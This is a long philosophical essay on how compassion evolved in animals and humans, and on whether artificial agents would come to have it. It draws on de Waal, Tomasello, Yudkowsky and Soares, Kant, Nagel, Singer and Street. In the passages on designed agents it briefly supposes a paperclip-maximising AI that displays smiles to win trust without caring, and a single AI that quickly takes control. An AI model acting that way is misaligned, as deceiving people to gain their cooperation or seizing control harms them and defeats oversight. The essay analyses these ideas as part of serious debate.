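The primatologist Frans de Waal compared empathy to a Russian doll, with the oldest ability, state matching, at the centre. When an animal sees another's fear, some of the brain processes behind its own fear become active, and it comes to share the fear. Emotional contagion requires only state matching. The next layer is sympathetic concern, in which the animal also takes in the other animal's situation and tries to comfort it, as a chimpanzee may put an arm around the loser of a fight. The outermost layer is perspective-taking, which lets an animal work out what the other needs even when its own needs are different. Compassion could begin with sympathetic concern, before an animal can take another's point of view, though its help would often be clumsy.

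It is less certain that concern grows out of state matching. A father comforting a toddler frightened by a spider need not be frightened himself, and would comfort the child less well if he were. The parental-care account suggests that his concern comes instead from a system that responds to distress with caregiving and does not have to copy the distress. Perspective-taking does not guarantee concern either, as the torturer in the earlier comparison shows. De Waal accepted this, and counted perspective-taking as empathy only when it involves some emotional engagement.

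The developmental psychologist Michael Tomasello ranks agents by how they control their own behaviour. The table follows the sequence in his *An agency-based model of executive and metacognitive regulation* (2024), with names from his other work.

| Type of agent | First appeared in | New capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | Early vertebrates | Deciding whether to act on an opportunity or not |
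| Intentional | Early mammals | Imagining several actions and their results, choosing one and suppressing the others |
| Rational | Early great apes | Reviewing its own decisions in the light of new information |
| Socially normative | Early humans | Pursuing shared goals, and holding itself and its partners to shared standards |

Tomasello bases the early steps on living animals, using lizards to represent the first land vertebrates and squirrels to represent the first mammals. *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* objects that there is no clear reason to start with reptiles, since many fish and some invertebrates behave in quite sophisticated ways. It also objects that strict lines between the levels are hard to draw.

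Sympathy is not among the new capacities in the sequence. Protevi's *Outline of Michael Tomasello, A Natural History of Human Morality* reports that Tomasello treats sympathy as the simpler part of morality, with mechanisms found in mammalian parental care, and fairness as the more complex part. If so, sympathy and intentional agency both appear in mammals, but neither produced the other. Greater agency would still change what a sympathetic animal could do. An animal that can compare two actions could leave its food to fetch a pup, and one that can review its decisions could notice that its help was not working. People can also promise to come back tomorrow and feel guilty if they don't.

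Tomasello thinks that human concern for others went beyond that of other great apes because early humans could not survive alone. In *A Natural History of Human Morality*, he starts from the help that great apes already give to kin and friends, and argues that from about two million years ago humans came to depend on food they could get only together. Tomasello, Melis and colleagues (2012), in *Two Key Steps in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*, conclude that each forager "had a direct interest in the well-being of their partners". Foragers could also choose their partners, and those who hogged the food went hungry. In Scientific American, Tomasello describes the result as a motive to feel sympathy for existing or prospective partners and to help them.

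The logic resembles Hamilton's rule, with dependence in the place of relatedness. Let s be the helper's stake in a partner, meaning the share of the partner's gain that eventually comes back to the helper. Helping then pays when

sb > c

If s is 0.3, an act that takes 1 from the helper and gives 4 to the partner returns 1.2 to the helper, so selection can favour it. If anyone else would do as well as the partner, s is close to zero and the same act is a loss. Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera also note the temptation to let somebody else look after one's valued partners.

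Unlike the agents that Christov-Moore and colleagues describe, the hunters in Tomasello's account could want an injured companion to recover without calculating their own stake in the recovery.

This explanation is weakest when the companion may never recover. Tooby and Cosmides compare the problem to a bank refusing a borrower because he needs the money. A badly hurt forager needs help most and is least likely to return it. Saving someone who is drowning within reach of a branch is still worthwhile, since a little effort restores them completely, but months of nursing for an uncertain result are not. Tooby and Cosmides suggest that people solved the problem by becoming irreplaceable. A companion who offers what nobody else can is worth helping for a long time, and this may be why people want others to value them as individuals. Tooby and Cosmides knew of no experiments on the traits their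 explanation predicts when they wrote.

### Why anyone helps a stranger

Parental care and partnership both exclude strangers. Darwin supposed that lions and tigers sympathise only with their own young. He thought that even social animals confine their sympathy to their own community. He also knew of herds that expel a wounded member or gore it to death, which he called "almost the blackest fact in natural history". Yet people pull strangers out of rivers and send money to disaster victims on other continents.

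One explanation is that people respond to cues that once predicted when helping was worthwhile. Sznycer, Delton and colleagues argue in *The ecological rationality of helping others* (2019) that ancestral strangers were much more likely to meet again than strangers in a modern city. People would often have lost more by mistaking a good future partner for a bad one than by helping a bad one once, so a generous first response could benefit them on average. When the stranger was in need, help achieved more relative to what the helper gave up, since a little spare food can save a starving person's life. People may still respond this way in cities, even though they are less likely to meet a stranger again.

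Sznycer and colleagues tested two such cues. In their first study, 132 students read a note from a supposed partner, actually played by a computer. In some notes the partner was happily planning to study abroad, and in others the partner had been ill for most of a year and could not afford the extra time to graduate. The students then made a series of private choices between money for themselves and $19 for the partner, knowing there was a small chance that one choice would count. They gave up about $5 for a partner who was doing well and about $11 for one in need. Their ratings of compassion statistically accounted for 42 per cent of the difference.

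A second study, with 156 students, added information about how much the partner had been willing to sacrifice for them. Students gave up about $13 so that a generous partner would get $21, but only $6 when the partner was ungenerous, and need no longer had a significant overall effect. Evidence of how much a stranger valued them therefore predicted students' help better than the stranger's need did. Students had reported much more compassion for a needy partner, but they gave these ratings before learning how generous the partner had been, so their feelings may have changed afterwards.

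These results fit the idea that people treat strangers as possible friends. They fit Preston's model less well, since a mother rat does not check whether a pup would do the same for her. A student short of money is not much like an infant, however, and a stranger's toddler in a pond might bring out the response that Preston describes, whatever the toddler's parents had done. Each explanation could be right about a different kind of help. Both predict that one identifiable victim will move people more than thousands of anonymous ones, as researchers generally find. Together they only partly explain why some people donate to help thousands of distant strangers.

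Culture may explain more. Li, Grueneisen and Tomasello (2026), in *Evolutionary foundations of social identity*, propose that around 130,000 years ago human groups grew too large for everyone to know one another, so people began to recognise fellow members by language, clothing and customs, and to want to live up to the group's standards. Children seem to follow a similar course. Three-year-olds share more equally with a partner who helped them get a reward, and by four or five children favour anyone assigned to their own group, even when the groups differ only in the colour of their clothes. Shared norms can therefore lead people to help strangers.

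The extension stops at the edge of the group, however. Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera say that early modern humans regarded outsiders as competitors or free riders who deserved none of the group's food. Within the group, norms explain only part of why people help. In his Tanner lecture, Tomasello argues that children help fairly indiscriminately from around their first birthday, without learning it from adults, and only later begin to consider who will repay them and who is watching. As children grow up, they seem to become more selective in some kinds of help and less selective in others. Helping whoever was nearby would have been a safe rule for toddlers when nearly everyone nearby was family or a familiar carer.

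Darwin explains wider sympathy through both culture and reason. As tribes unite into nations, he says, each person sees by "the simplest reason" that they should extend sympathy to fellow citizens they will never meet, and then only "an artificial barrier" separates them from the people of other nations. Concern for animals comes later. A few people practise it, the young learn it from instruction and example, and it eventually becomes public opinion. His evidence that early sympathy was narrow deserves little trust, because it came largely from hostile travellers' tales about "savages", but the idea that care can be extended outward has held up better. In *The Social Science of Caregiving*, Gopnik, Levi and Ugolnik (2025) treat care for offspring as the basic biological case and trace its extension to the old, the sick and distant communities, often through religious and public institutions.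 They also report Schwitzgebel's argument that people do better to extend the concern they already have for those close to them than to project their own preferences onto others.

Concern can be extended in this way only if some concern already exists, and the result depends on what that original concern was. Darwin's reasoning bees, for example, could follow the same steps and come to care about the workers of every hive while still killing their brothers.

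## The view that compassion is a shortcut of minds with limited foresight

Darwin expected reasoning to broaden the sympathy that social animals already felt. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, researchers who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, think people have such broad sympathy partly because their ancestors could not reason very well. They argue this in *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

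On this view, compassion belongs to a middle range of minds. An animal below that range cannot model what another is feeling. A mind above it could work out whom to help and what it would get in return, so it would not need a feeling to do roughly the same job. Human ancestors were in between because they depended on allies and could guess at one another's thoughts, but could not manage their alliances by explicit reasoning.

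### How an ape comes to wince

An ape in a group full of rivals needs to know who is a friend and who is about to betray it. Other apes' brains are far too complicated to understand from the outside. In an earlier essay, *Sympathetic Minds* (2009), Yudkowsky says that a person who tried to build a theory of brains from scratch, the way we study gravity, would not find a good hypothesis in a lifetime. But every ape has a brain of almost the same design as its rivals', so it can pretend to have another ape's wants and knowledge, let its own brain run, and see what it would do.

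When someone drops a rock on their toe, an onlooker automatically imagines what is happening in the other person's head. The imagined pain is not fully separate from the onlooker's own feelings, so the onlooker winces. Soares (2022), in *Niceness is unnatural*, suggests that this would happen easily if the brain uses the same machinery to represent itself and other people, because the two models would already be in compatible formats. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that the machinery for modelling others came first and that natural selection later reused it to give the ape an idea of "me". Levin and his colleagues put self-monitoring first.

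Wincing at another's pain does not relieve it, so the account also has to include a motive to help. In the 2009 essay, Yudkowsky uses "empathy" to mean predicting another's brain with one's own, and "sympathy" to mean hurting when the other hurts. Sympathy changes what an animal finds rewarding. It may have begun with mothers and siblings, because what a relative wanted was usually related to its reproductive success. A mother who smiled when her child smiled and winced when it winced would help it in many situations, without needing a separate instinct for each.

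Compassion needed only a small change to mirroring machinery that the brain already had. An abstract desire that relatives get what they want, which an engineer might have preferred, would have required a definition of "wanting" somewhere in the brain.

The same change would have helped with allies. A vampire bat's urge to share blood covers only one kind of favour, whereas an animal that feels bad when its friends feel bad will do them many kinds and avoid making them angry. Yudkowsky thinks the most formidable human was more often the one with the most friends than the strongest or the cleverest. He also thinks human sympathy is on by default and people switch it off for enemies, though he says he is not sure and his knowledge of anthropology is limited.

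### One goodwill from several bonds

Family, mates and allies matter to reproduction for different reasons, and selection could have produced a separate motive for each, with its own limits. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, familial love, romantic love and friendship blurred together in humans into general kindness. A person can therefore feel goodwill toward someone who is not a relative, mate or ally. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the blurring to shortcuts that evolution took "at a very specific stage of brain sophistication".

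Two imaginary alien species illustrate how evolution might have gone differently. The first became good at mathematics before it began living in large groups. Selection might then have given its members exact kinship instincts, so that they would recognise a full sibling as sharing 50 per cent of their genes and a full cousin 12.5 per cent, as in Hamilton's rule. They might form alliances only on the basis of shared genes or explicit agreements, and never develop a feeling of kinship that could extend to anyone else.

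The second species resembles ants. A worker ant is much more closely related to her queen than the members of an equally large human organisation are to one another. Aliens with this pattern of relatedness could run enormous societies without any general sense of friendship or reciprocity. Yudkowsky and Soares take the idea from science fiction and say it gives some support to the cliché of giant insects that cooperate well but have no empathy for humans.

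The ant example is more convincing than the mathematical aliens, because real insects cooperate on a vast scale without anything like general goodwill. An alien that can multiply fractions would still have to work out who its cousins are from clues such as scent or having grown up together. If those clues were as rough as ours, its kinship feelings might be just as easy to misdirect. Recognising relatives precisely would do more than skill at arithmetic to keep those feelings from extending to non-relatives.

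Even in humans, the blurring alone does not produce concern for everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares think such concern also required a particular cultural history. They give much of the credit for the end of most slavery to the Christian belief that God made all people and that they have equal standing before him. They doubt anyone yet knows whether a society can stay universalist for a century or two without such a religion.

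### What calculation costs

If goodwill is only a rough substitute for working out one's interests, it needs some advantage over doing the calculation, such as taking less mental work. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (Tyre and Wentworth, 2023), a written dialogue on the forum LessWrong, Eli Tyre suggests that people with more computing capacity would lie and calculate their personal advantage much more. Both take a lot of mental work, so people do them imperfectly and others can catch them out. Someone who secretly treats every friendship as an investment has to keep estimating what each friend is worth and remember what they have pretended to each. Someone who cares about their friends can skip this work and will usually act in much the same way.

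The AI researcher Beren Millidge makes a more general version of the argument in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025), where he describes values as distilled heuristics for the game theory of cooperation. The rule "Thou shalt not steal" saves people from working out each time whether the owner or the neighbours would retaliate. An agent with unlimited computing power could calculate exactly when to cooperate and when to cheat. Millidge thinks it would then have no values in the moral philosopher's sense, even if it always calculated that it should cooperate.

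Tyre isn't sure how far this goes. He expects this sort of kindness to be less common in AI systems, which can have much more computing capacity than a human brain. But he also guesses that at any brain size some problems will be too hard to solve in full, and that simple rules will still do better on those. He then wonders whether a capable enough mind could avoid choosing between full solutions and simple rules by picking the right level of approximation for each situation. Such a mind might still follow a rule like "help your friends", but if it dropped the rule whenever it stopped being useful, its preference for helping would be instrumental rather than compassionate.

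A reader of the dialogue took Tyre's claim to be about how humans would have evolved with more computing capacity. On this reading, everyone's brain would have grown, so people would have become better at catching liars as well as at lying. Caring about friends would have declined only if lying had improved faster than detection. The top of the middle range therefore depends on how quickly each improves, as well as on brain size.

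Tyre's partner in the dialogue, John Wentworth, calls humans a jumble of hard-coded urges and general-purpose search. He repeats a saying that humans are the least general intelligence that could take over the world, because they would have done it sooner if less generality had been enough. Because developers might train an AI well past that point, he expects its motives to depend less on instinct. Tyre replied that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, seemed fairly general but was probably still closer to a pile of overlapping heuristics. If Tyre was right, an agent can become quite general without giving up shortcuts.

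### Other ways to do the same work

In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares responds to people who hope that an AI trained among other agents would become compassionate, much as humans did. He summarises their argument as follows. No simple change to human psychology would make people much more successful at reproducing. Sociopathy has not spread to everyone, they say, because people are good at spotting partners who do not really care about them, so it is useful to care in a way that others can verify.

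Soares replies that compassion is only one way to make alliances and trust easier, which is presumably how it helped human ancestors to have more children. A long record of honesty could do the same, as could a mind that others can read or a complete merger with potential allies. If partners could inspect an agent's reasoning, they could see that it would keep a bargain, and the agent would not have to care about them. Millidge similarly thinks that many human values would lose their purpose if AI systems could read one another's minds or merge.

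Soares next argues that even if a mind solves the problem of trust by adopting some of its partners' goals, it could do so in many ways. It might adopt those goals to a greater or lesser extent, stay patient for a longer or shorter time, and guard against fakers differently. It might be sensitive to some kinds of cheating and miss others, and it might draw the line between tolerance and friendship somewhere unfamiliar. Soares thinks a very different mind would probably differ so much in these details that people would not recognise the result as niceness. Power corrupts humans, for example, and a slightly different kind of power might corrupt an alien mind in circumstances where nobody knew to expect it.

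Soares also argues that the result depends on how a mind is built. If the wince requires models of self and other in the same format, an AI may never wince. It might have nothing that corresponds to our emotions, and several separate parts might serve the functions that pain serves in us. He offers this as one example of how two minds with different designs can respond differently to the same incentives, not as proof that AIs will lack empathy. The book's supplement compares this to a robot arm. Someone who had seen only biological arms might expect every arm to need soft skin and blood, but a metal arm with a motor works well without either. Soares's further argument, that an AI might discard its kindness on reflection, concerns whether compassion lasts once a mind has it.

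The argument about substitutes shows that compassion is not *necessary* for cooperation. It is much stronger for designed agents than for animals, since no ape could open its mind for inspection or merge with an ally, and a reputation for honesty takes time to build. The argument about detail is weaker than Soares suggests. People differ a great deal in how patient they are, how easily they trust and how widely they care, yet most are still recognisably kind to someone. Some settings also matter far more than others. A compassionate mind may lose patience quickly, but it must adopt some of its partners' goals.

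### Whether the leak would last

Yudkowsky and Soares offer the wincing story as "one guess" and add that the real story is probably more tangled and may have roots long before primates. If so, the first sympathetic animals may not have needed to predict clever rivals, and the lower end of the middle range would come much earlier than tribal politics among apes.

The leak also explains emotional contagion better than it explains concern, since an onlooker who winces can look away. Accurately modelling another person's feelings doesn't guarantee sharing them. In the comments on *Against empathy-by-default*, an essay by the researcher Steven Byrnes, one reader describes chuckling as he vividly imagines his opponent's dismay at his sudden comeback in a strategy game.

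Millidge argued in 2023 that a basic form of empathy is a by-product of how the mammalian brain learns. The brain cannot try out every situation, so it learns to predict how rewarding a new one will be from its resemblance to familiar ones. Someone else's pain resembles one's own, so some of the bad feeling should spill over. In Millidge's view, evolution can then develop this empathy or restrict it, for instance by excluding rivals. Byrnes, in reply, doubts that the spillover could survive for long without something to maintain it.

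Byrnes replies that the brain quickly learns to tell similar things apart. A child who loves tofu may be drawn to feta at first because the two look alike, but one bite is enough to correct this. Similarly, eating tofu relieves hunger and watching a friend eat it does not, so the brain should soon learn to value the two differently. Byrnes accepts that a baby who likes hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one, but he expects ordinary learning to remove the mistake almost at once unless a specific evolved mechanism prevents the correction. He also points out that people have submitted to torture out of empathy, which is hard to explain by a passing unpleasant association.

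One reader suggested that compassion might not need a special mechanism. A young social animal depends so heavily on others that their welfare often predicts its own, so it could learn to value their welfare. Byrnes replied that people don't usually keep habits once the reason for them has gone. For example, he wasn't allowed to drive as a child, but he started driving without hesitation when he was old enough.

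Yudkowsky's 2009 essay offers a partial answer to Byrnes, which is that selection favoured the step from prediction to sympathy. Selection could also have favoured whatever keeps that step from being unlearned. If so, people care about others because caring for kin and allies helped their ancestors to reproduce, much as the parental-care view holds, and the leak from prediction to sympathy was only a starting point. The shortcut view still adds an explanation of why the caring became so general, and the claim that better reasoners might never have acquired it.

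Modern people are a poor test of that last claim. They can calculate relatedness and study game theory, yet most still care about their friends. This is consistent with Yudkowsky and Soares's claim, which is about what human ancestors could work out while the motive was evolving. A mind that acquires compassion in the middle range need not lose it when it develops beyond that range.

### Aliens and designed agents

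A trait with an accidental origin may still be common, as the repeated evolution of eyes shows. The conditions required for the wincing story do not look especially rare. Members of any evolved social species live among others with nearly the same kind of brain, and a lineage that develops general reasoning in small steps must pass through a period of reasoning poorly. Yudkowsky conceded in *Sympathetic Minds* that since mirroring happened once, it could happen again, and that a significant fraction of evolved alien species might have sympathy.

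Millidge thinks such values are much less arbitrary. Cooperation has evolved independently many times, and he sees affection and friendship in many other mammals. He expects similar values to emerge wherever agents have roughly equal power, can gain from dealing with one another, remember past dealings, communicate well, face a real risk of being cheated and cannot compute everything. AIs that met these conditions might develop such values too. But his conditions explain cooperation better than compassion, because agents could meet all of them and still help one another only for what they get back.

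The shortcut view predicts that aliens are most likely to be compassionate if they came to rely on friends while they were still poor at calculating. Their compassion might not extend to humans. Yudkowsky and Soares say they would be saddened but not shocked if "only, say, 1 percent" of the aliens humans met cared about beings unlike themselves. The figure is an illustration, and it concerns universal kindness, which is rarer than sympathy within a species. Aliens without any sympathy might still trade with humans and keep treaties for fear of reprisal.

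Yudkowsky and Soares think AI is less likely to develop compassion. Developers train it by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. The network does not start with a humanlike brain to use as a model of people. It has no toes or pain signals, so it has to learn about a stubbed toe as a fact about something unlike itself. In an older essay, Yudkowsky imagines an agent that wants only to make paperclips but still needs people's cooperation. It would learn what makes people trust it, and might display a smile to gain that trust, without feeling anything on their behalf. Such an agent could become expert at calculating how to get cooperation without ever having needed friendship as a shortcut.

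This prediction is least certain where an AI's situation resembles the ape's. An AI that worked among copies of itself could use its own workings to predict them, although any resulting goodwill might extend only to the copies. Language models also learn a great deal about human values from text, as Millidge emphasises, but knowing about those values is different from holding them. In the dialogue with Tyre, Wentworth guesses that a trained AI would probably have a humanlike concept of happiness and use it in its thinking, but would not make human happiness its goal.

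The prediction also covers only compassion that appears without anyone aiming for it. Yudkowsky and Soares think researchers could in theory make an AI want the right things, but only with many decades of work and unlimited retries after failure. They think nobody will get those retries.

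## The view that general reason leads to compassion

Yudkowsky and Soares think that better reasoners might never have needed compassion. Philosophers in an older tradition hold nearly the opposite view, that an agent that reasons well enough will see itself as one among many and will then have reason to care about the others. On this view, the threshold for compassion is high, because an ape can be fond of its companions but only a general reasoner can see why a stranger's pain matters as much as a friend's.

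In *Raising good robots* (2017), the philosopher Regina Rini calls people who think this way "Celestials", because they take morality to be eternal, objective and binding on anything that can make choices. Her "Organics", among whom she counts Hume and Darwin, think morality grows out of the nature of particular creatures. Darwin's bees, which kill their brothers even though they reason well, illustrate the Organic view.

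Celestials often fail to distinguish three claims: that reason shows compassion to be right, that seeing this motivates an agent to help, and that agents who reason well become compassionate. A man can agree that he ought to send money to famine victims and feel no inclination to send any. Even if the argument motivated everyone who followed it, a very clever agent might spend its life on engineering and never consider it. Where compassion first appears depends on what agents come to want, but most of the philosophers' arguments are about what is right.

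### Three arguments for caring about others

Immanuel Kant argued in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that moral laws, including a duty to help others, bind every rational agent. Rini quotes his remark that the rule against lying "is valid not merely for human beings". Kant thought animals fall outside these laws because they act from instinct.

1. A rational agent may act on a principle only if it could also will that everyone act on it.
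2. An agent with limited powers has aims that it may be unable to achieve without help.
3. Such an agent cannot will that everyone ignore the needs of others, because it would be giving up help that it may want.
4. So it may not make a principle of ignoring the needs of others.

Kant grants that a world in which nobody helped anyone could exist, but he denies that someone who might need help could consistently will it. His argument is therefore weakest for an agent that needs nothing from anyone. Kant's defenders answer that no finite agent can rule out needing help, which is true of people but harder to believe of an agent whose power keeps growing.

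It is also unclear whether the argument leads to compassion or only to good conduct. Kant describes a philanthropist who has lost his sympathy for others through grief but still helps them from duty. Kant thinks this help has more moral worth than help given out of sympathy. This philanthropist could count as compassionate under Gilbert's definition, but not under Goetz and colleagues'.

Thomas Nagel tried to reach concern for others more directly in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). Suppose someone is standing on your foot.

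1. You take your pain to be a reason for it to stop.
2. You are one person among others who are equally real, so you can also describe the situation from outside, as one in which somebody is in pain.
3. Your judgement should survive the change of description. If it doesn't, you are treating yourself as the only fully real person.
4. From outside, the pain is a reason for anyone who can stop it to do so.
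5. So other people's pain gives you a reason to stop it.

According to Thomas in *The Solipsism of Self-Interest*, Nagel charges that a sceptic unmoved by moral considerations implicitly denies that other people have experiences. In the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's summary of the idea, if it is good for me to have something, I must regard it as good absolutely that I have it. Nagel compares this with prudence. A person who feels no desire today to avoid next week's toothache still has a reason to see the dentist, because next week is as real as today.

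If the argument works, it leads to something very close to compassion. *Nagel's Internalism* reports that Nagel defines pure altruism as one person's interest directly influencing another's actions, because that interest is itself a reason to act. This altruism does not depend on prior sympathy.

Many critics reject the fourth step. A chess player can believe that every player has a reason to win without thinking that she has any reason to help her opponent win. An egoist can say that each person has a reason to end their own pain without treating anybody as unreal. Nagel replied that such a person cannot make the same full judgement about himself from outside, because accepting a reason involves some motive to act on it. But the egoist may not see that as a failure of reasoning. Powell, in *Revisiting Nagel on Altruism*, argues that any argument of this kind must fail. Nagel himself conceded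 in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that some reasons belong only to the person who has them, though he still thought that pain gives everyone a reason to relieve it.

Peter Singer's argument in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) begins with people who already live in groups and care about relatives and friends.

1. People who live together have to justify their conduct to one another, and "it benefits me" persuades nobody else.
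2. A justification that the whole group can accept has to give similar interests the same weight, whoever has them.
3. Viewed impartially, one's own group is only one group among others.
4. So a consistent reasoner will give equal weight to the similar interests of everyone who has interests, including animals.

Singer compares reasoning to an escalator, because a person who steps on may be carried further than they meant to go. This is a claim about what tends to happen as well as what is right. Of the three arguments, it is the most informative about actual reasoners, but it also relies on the most assumptions. An agent so powerful that it never had to justify itself to anyone might never start reasoning this way. And a person who notices that a neighbour's pain and a stranger's pain are alike could become consistent by ceasing to care about the neighbour. Most people don't, presumably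 because they are surer that their neighbour matters than that the difference between neighbours and strangers does, and that confidence comes from the affections they started with.

Fully impartial concern may also be hard to recognise as compassion. Rini imagines a driverless car taking your two children to school when three other children appear on the slippery road ahead. The car can avoid them only by swerving into a flooded ditch, where your two will almost certainly drown. A car that counted every child equally would swerve. Singer allows parents to favour their own children, but only because people who tried to look after all children equally would do it badly. That reason might not apply to a machine. Rini expects people would shut such machines down long before they could tell whether the machines were morally better or worse than themselves.

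### Whether evolution explains impartial concern away

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the philosopher Sharon Street challenged the idea that reason discovers moral truths. She argues against realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad regardless of anyone's attitudes. Natural selection has heavily influenced what people value, including their own survival and their children's welfare. Street asks realists how this influence relates to the truths they believe in.

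If natural selection shaped our values for reasons unrelated to moral truth, it would be a remarkable coincidence for them to be correct. Street compares this to setting sail for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the course. The alternative is that selection favoured ancestors who perceived the moral truth. Street thinks this is poor science. Parents who valued their children's lives raised more children whether or not there was any independent truth about what they ought to value, so the truth adds nothing to the explanation.

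Street also expects the reply that people can correct their values by reasoning. They can, but they judge each value by their other values, which selection also influenced. She concludes that value depends on the attitudes of creatures that value things. If she is right, a perfectly consistent agent with no concern for anyone else would not be making a mistake.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer adapted this kind of argument in *The Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason* (2012). To the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, it seemed self-evident that he should pursue his own good, and also that he should give as much weight to anyone else's good as to his own. He could not show that either principle was more rational than the other. De Lazari-Radek and Singer point out that natural selection easily explains the appeal of self-interest and our favouritism towards relatives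 and allies. It does not easily explain impartial benevolence, since a parent who cared no more for their own children than for strangers' would leave fewer descendants.

They credit reason instead. Selection would have favoured reasoning for its practical uses, but a creature that can reason may also grasp truths of no use for survival, as people do in advanced mathematics. Besides the lack of an evolutionary explanation, they ask that the principle seem self-evident after careful reflection and that other careful thinkers have reached it independently.

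This is a serious answer to Street, because it identifies a moral belief that selection does not obviously explain. But the argument works by elimination, so it must also rule out indirect explanations. Perhaps people generalised a sympathy that had evolved for other purposes. On Yudkowsky and Soares's account, several narrow bonds blurred into a general goodwill, which a particular religious history then widened. De Lazari-Radek and Singer could reply that people use reason when they generalise, but this would not show that the conclusion is true independently of the sympathy.

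Another difficulty is that the principle of benevolence requires an agent to count everyone's good equally but doesn't specify what anyone's good consists of. The belief that pain is bad is one of the easiest to explain by natural selection, since animals that didn't mind injury were less likely to survive. If Street's argument undermines that belief, a benevolent reasoner would still know that it should weigh everyone's pain equally, but it wouldn't know that it should relieve any of it.

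### Whether understanding suffering is enough

A realist can defend the belief that pain is bad by saying that anyone in agony can feel that it is bad, without having to infer it. The British philosopher David Pearce, who campaigns for the abolition of suffering, bases a case for compassion on this idea. He argues that knowing which nerves are firing in another creature gives only a partial understanding of its agony. To understand it fully, one would also have to know how it feels, including the overwhelming urgency that it stop. A mind that fully understood someone else's agony would therefore want to end it, just as it would want to end its own.

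In *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), Pearce mentions people with mirror-touch synaesthesia, who feel a touch on their own body when they see somebody else touched. He thinks our ordinary indifference is a kind of ignorance. Evolution gave each of us the false feeling of being the centre of the world because that feeling helped our genes. On his view, a machine that turned people into paperclips would be missing an enormous range of facts about what it was destroying, so it would hardly deserve to be called superintelligent.

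If Pearce is correct, anyone who sees what is right also wants to do it. To the objection that a torturer can follow his victim's pain closely, Pearce replies that the torturer knows how the victim will react but not how the pain feels. If he knew how it felt, he would stop.

However, as with emotional contagion, a mind that shares another's agony could escape it by cutting the connection. Pearce can reply that this would make the mind ignorant again, but his argument doesn't rule out an agent that prefers ignorance. It is also not obvious why an agent would seek such knowledge. A surgeon can operate well without feeling the incision, and an agent might predict and outwit people from their behaviour alone. Full understanding would also include the torturer's enjoyment, so the agent would still have to decide how to weigh one experience against another. In any case, the argument offers little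 reassurance about AI, because Pearce doubts that digital computers can have unified experiences.

### Compassion as a condition of survival

In 2009, LessWrong commenters debated a different argument that reason leads to compassion. Stefan Pernar, who had written a novel on the theme called *Jame5*, claimed that any sufficiently rational mind would recognise compassion as a universal value. He started from the premise that existing is better than not existing. Following Kant, he said that a rational agent must be able to want everyone to follow its principle, so "ensure my existence" has to become "ensure continued co-existence". He thought that an advanced AI given an uncompassionate goal by its makers would come to suspect that the goal was a mistake, and would reinterpret it.

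Pernar's evidence was that compassion had become a central doctrine in widely separated religious traditions, and he named Zoroaster, Buddha, Lao Zi and Jesus. One commenter answered that compassion had evolved only once, as part of mammalian biology. Another added that similar ideas among humans show only that humans are alike, and that signs of morality in dogs, wolves or birds would be better evidence. The second reply is stronger because the commenter specified what evidence would count. But even if compassion had appeared in several animal lineages, this would support the view that it comes from social life, because those animals are not general reasoners.

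The same critic then asked what the proof assumed. The proof works only if every agent prefers existing to not existing and wants its principles to be universal. An agent that cares only about paperclips meets neither condition. It would let someone melt it down if that produced more paperclips, and it would override people who disagreed without minding that it could not justify this to them. A defender replied that any agent with a goal has to exist at least long enough to achieve it. That is true for most goals, but it makes survival only a means to the goal, and helping others in order to survive is then only a means too. Pernar himself said that compassion would emerge as a "sub goal", which is not compassion as defined here.

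The critics also pointed out that the pressure to coexist depends on having rivals. A large population of AIs might have to get along for a long time, but a single AI that quickly took control would not. In *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, Vallstrom (2024) makes a related argument that does not rely on rationality. If AIs met the conditions for evolution, he argues, they would face the same pressure to cooperate that living things do. Selection would then play the role that Pernar gave to reason, and it might produce cooperation without any underlying concern for others.

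Yudkowsky joined the argument when another commenter proposed a test for objective morality. If someone could rerun the history of life many times and similar values kept emerging, the commenter said, believers in objective morality could declare victory. Yudkowsky asked why that should affect what one *should* do. If nearly every biological species turned out to want only endless pleasure supplied by machines, he would call that a sad fact about alien psychology. His reply gives the other reason to keep two of the Celestials' claims separate, which is that reasoners might all acquire a value that isn't right.

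### Reason, desire and orthogonality

The classic objection to this view comes from David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume held that reason can tell us what is true and how to get what we want, but cannot give us the desire itself. He wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. But he thought people naturally sympathise with one another, and that this sympathy, rather than reason, moves them to help.

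The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the orthogonality thesis in 2012 as a claim about all possible agents. He allows that members of an intelligent social species might be loyal to their group, resent free-riders and worry about their reputations. But in a passage that *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* quotes, he says an artificial mind "need not care intrinsically about any of those things". Hume's theory would support the thesis, but his argument does not depend on it. Even if some moral beliefs motivate whoever holds them, a highly intelligent agent might never form those beliefs, or might have other desires strong enough to override them.

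*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people defend the orthogonality thesis as a claim about what is possible, then use it as evidence of what is likely. The objection is fair, because the possibility of a highly intelligent, uncaring agent shows only that intelligence does not guarantee compassion. How many intelligent agents would be uncaring depends on how such agents come to exist.

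Yudkowsky's argument against universal values is more general than Bostrom's. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), he argued that because minds are physical systems, for any argument that persuades one mind, another mind could be built that rejects it. Pernar accepted this but said it was irrelevant, because people will build only a small and fairly rational subset of the possible minds.

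Pernar had a point, because Yudkowsky's argument applies to arithmetic as well. Some possible mind would reject every proof that 7 + 5 = 12, but nobody concludes that a superintelligence might be unable to add. An agent that can't add will fail at almost everything it tries, so anyone who builds a capable agent will end up with one that can. The Celestials therefore need to show that an agent without compassion would also fail at something by its own standards. Kant and Nagel tried to show this by finding an inconsistency in the uncaring agent. If there is none, an agent could become extremely capable without ever having reason to notice that it lacked anything.

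### What a general intelligence would reflect on

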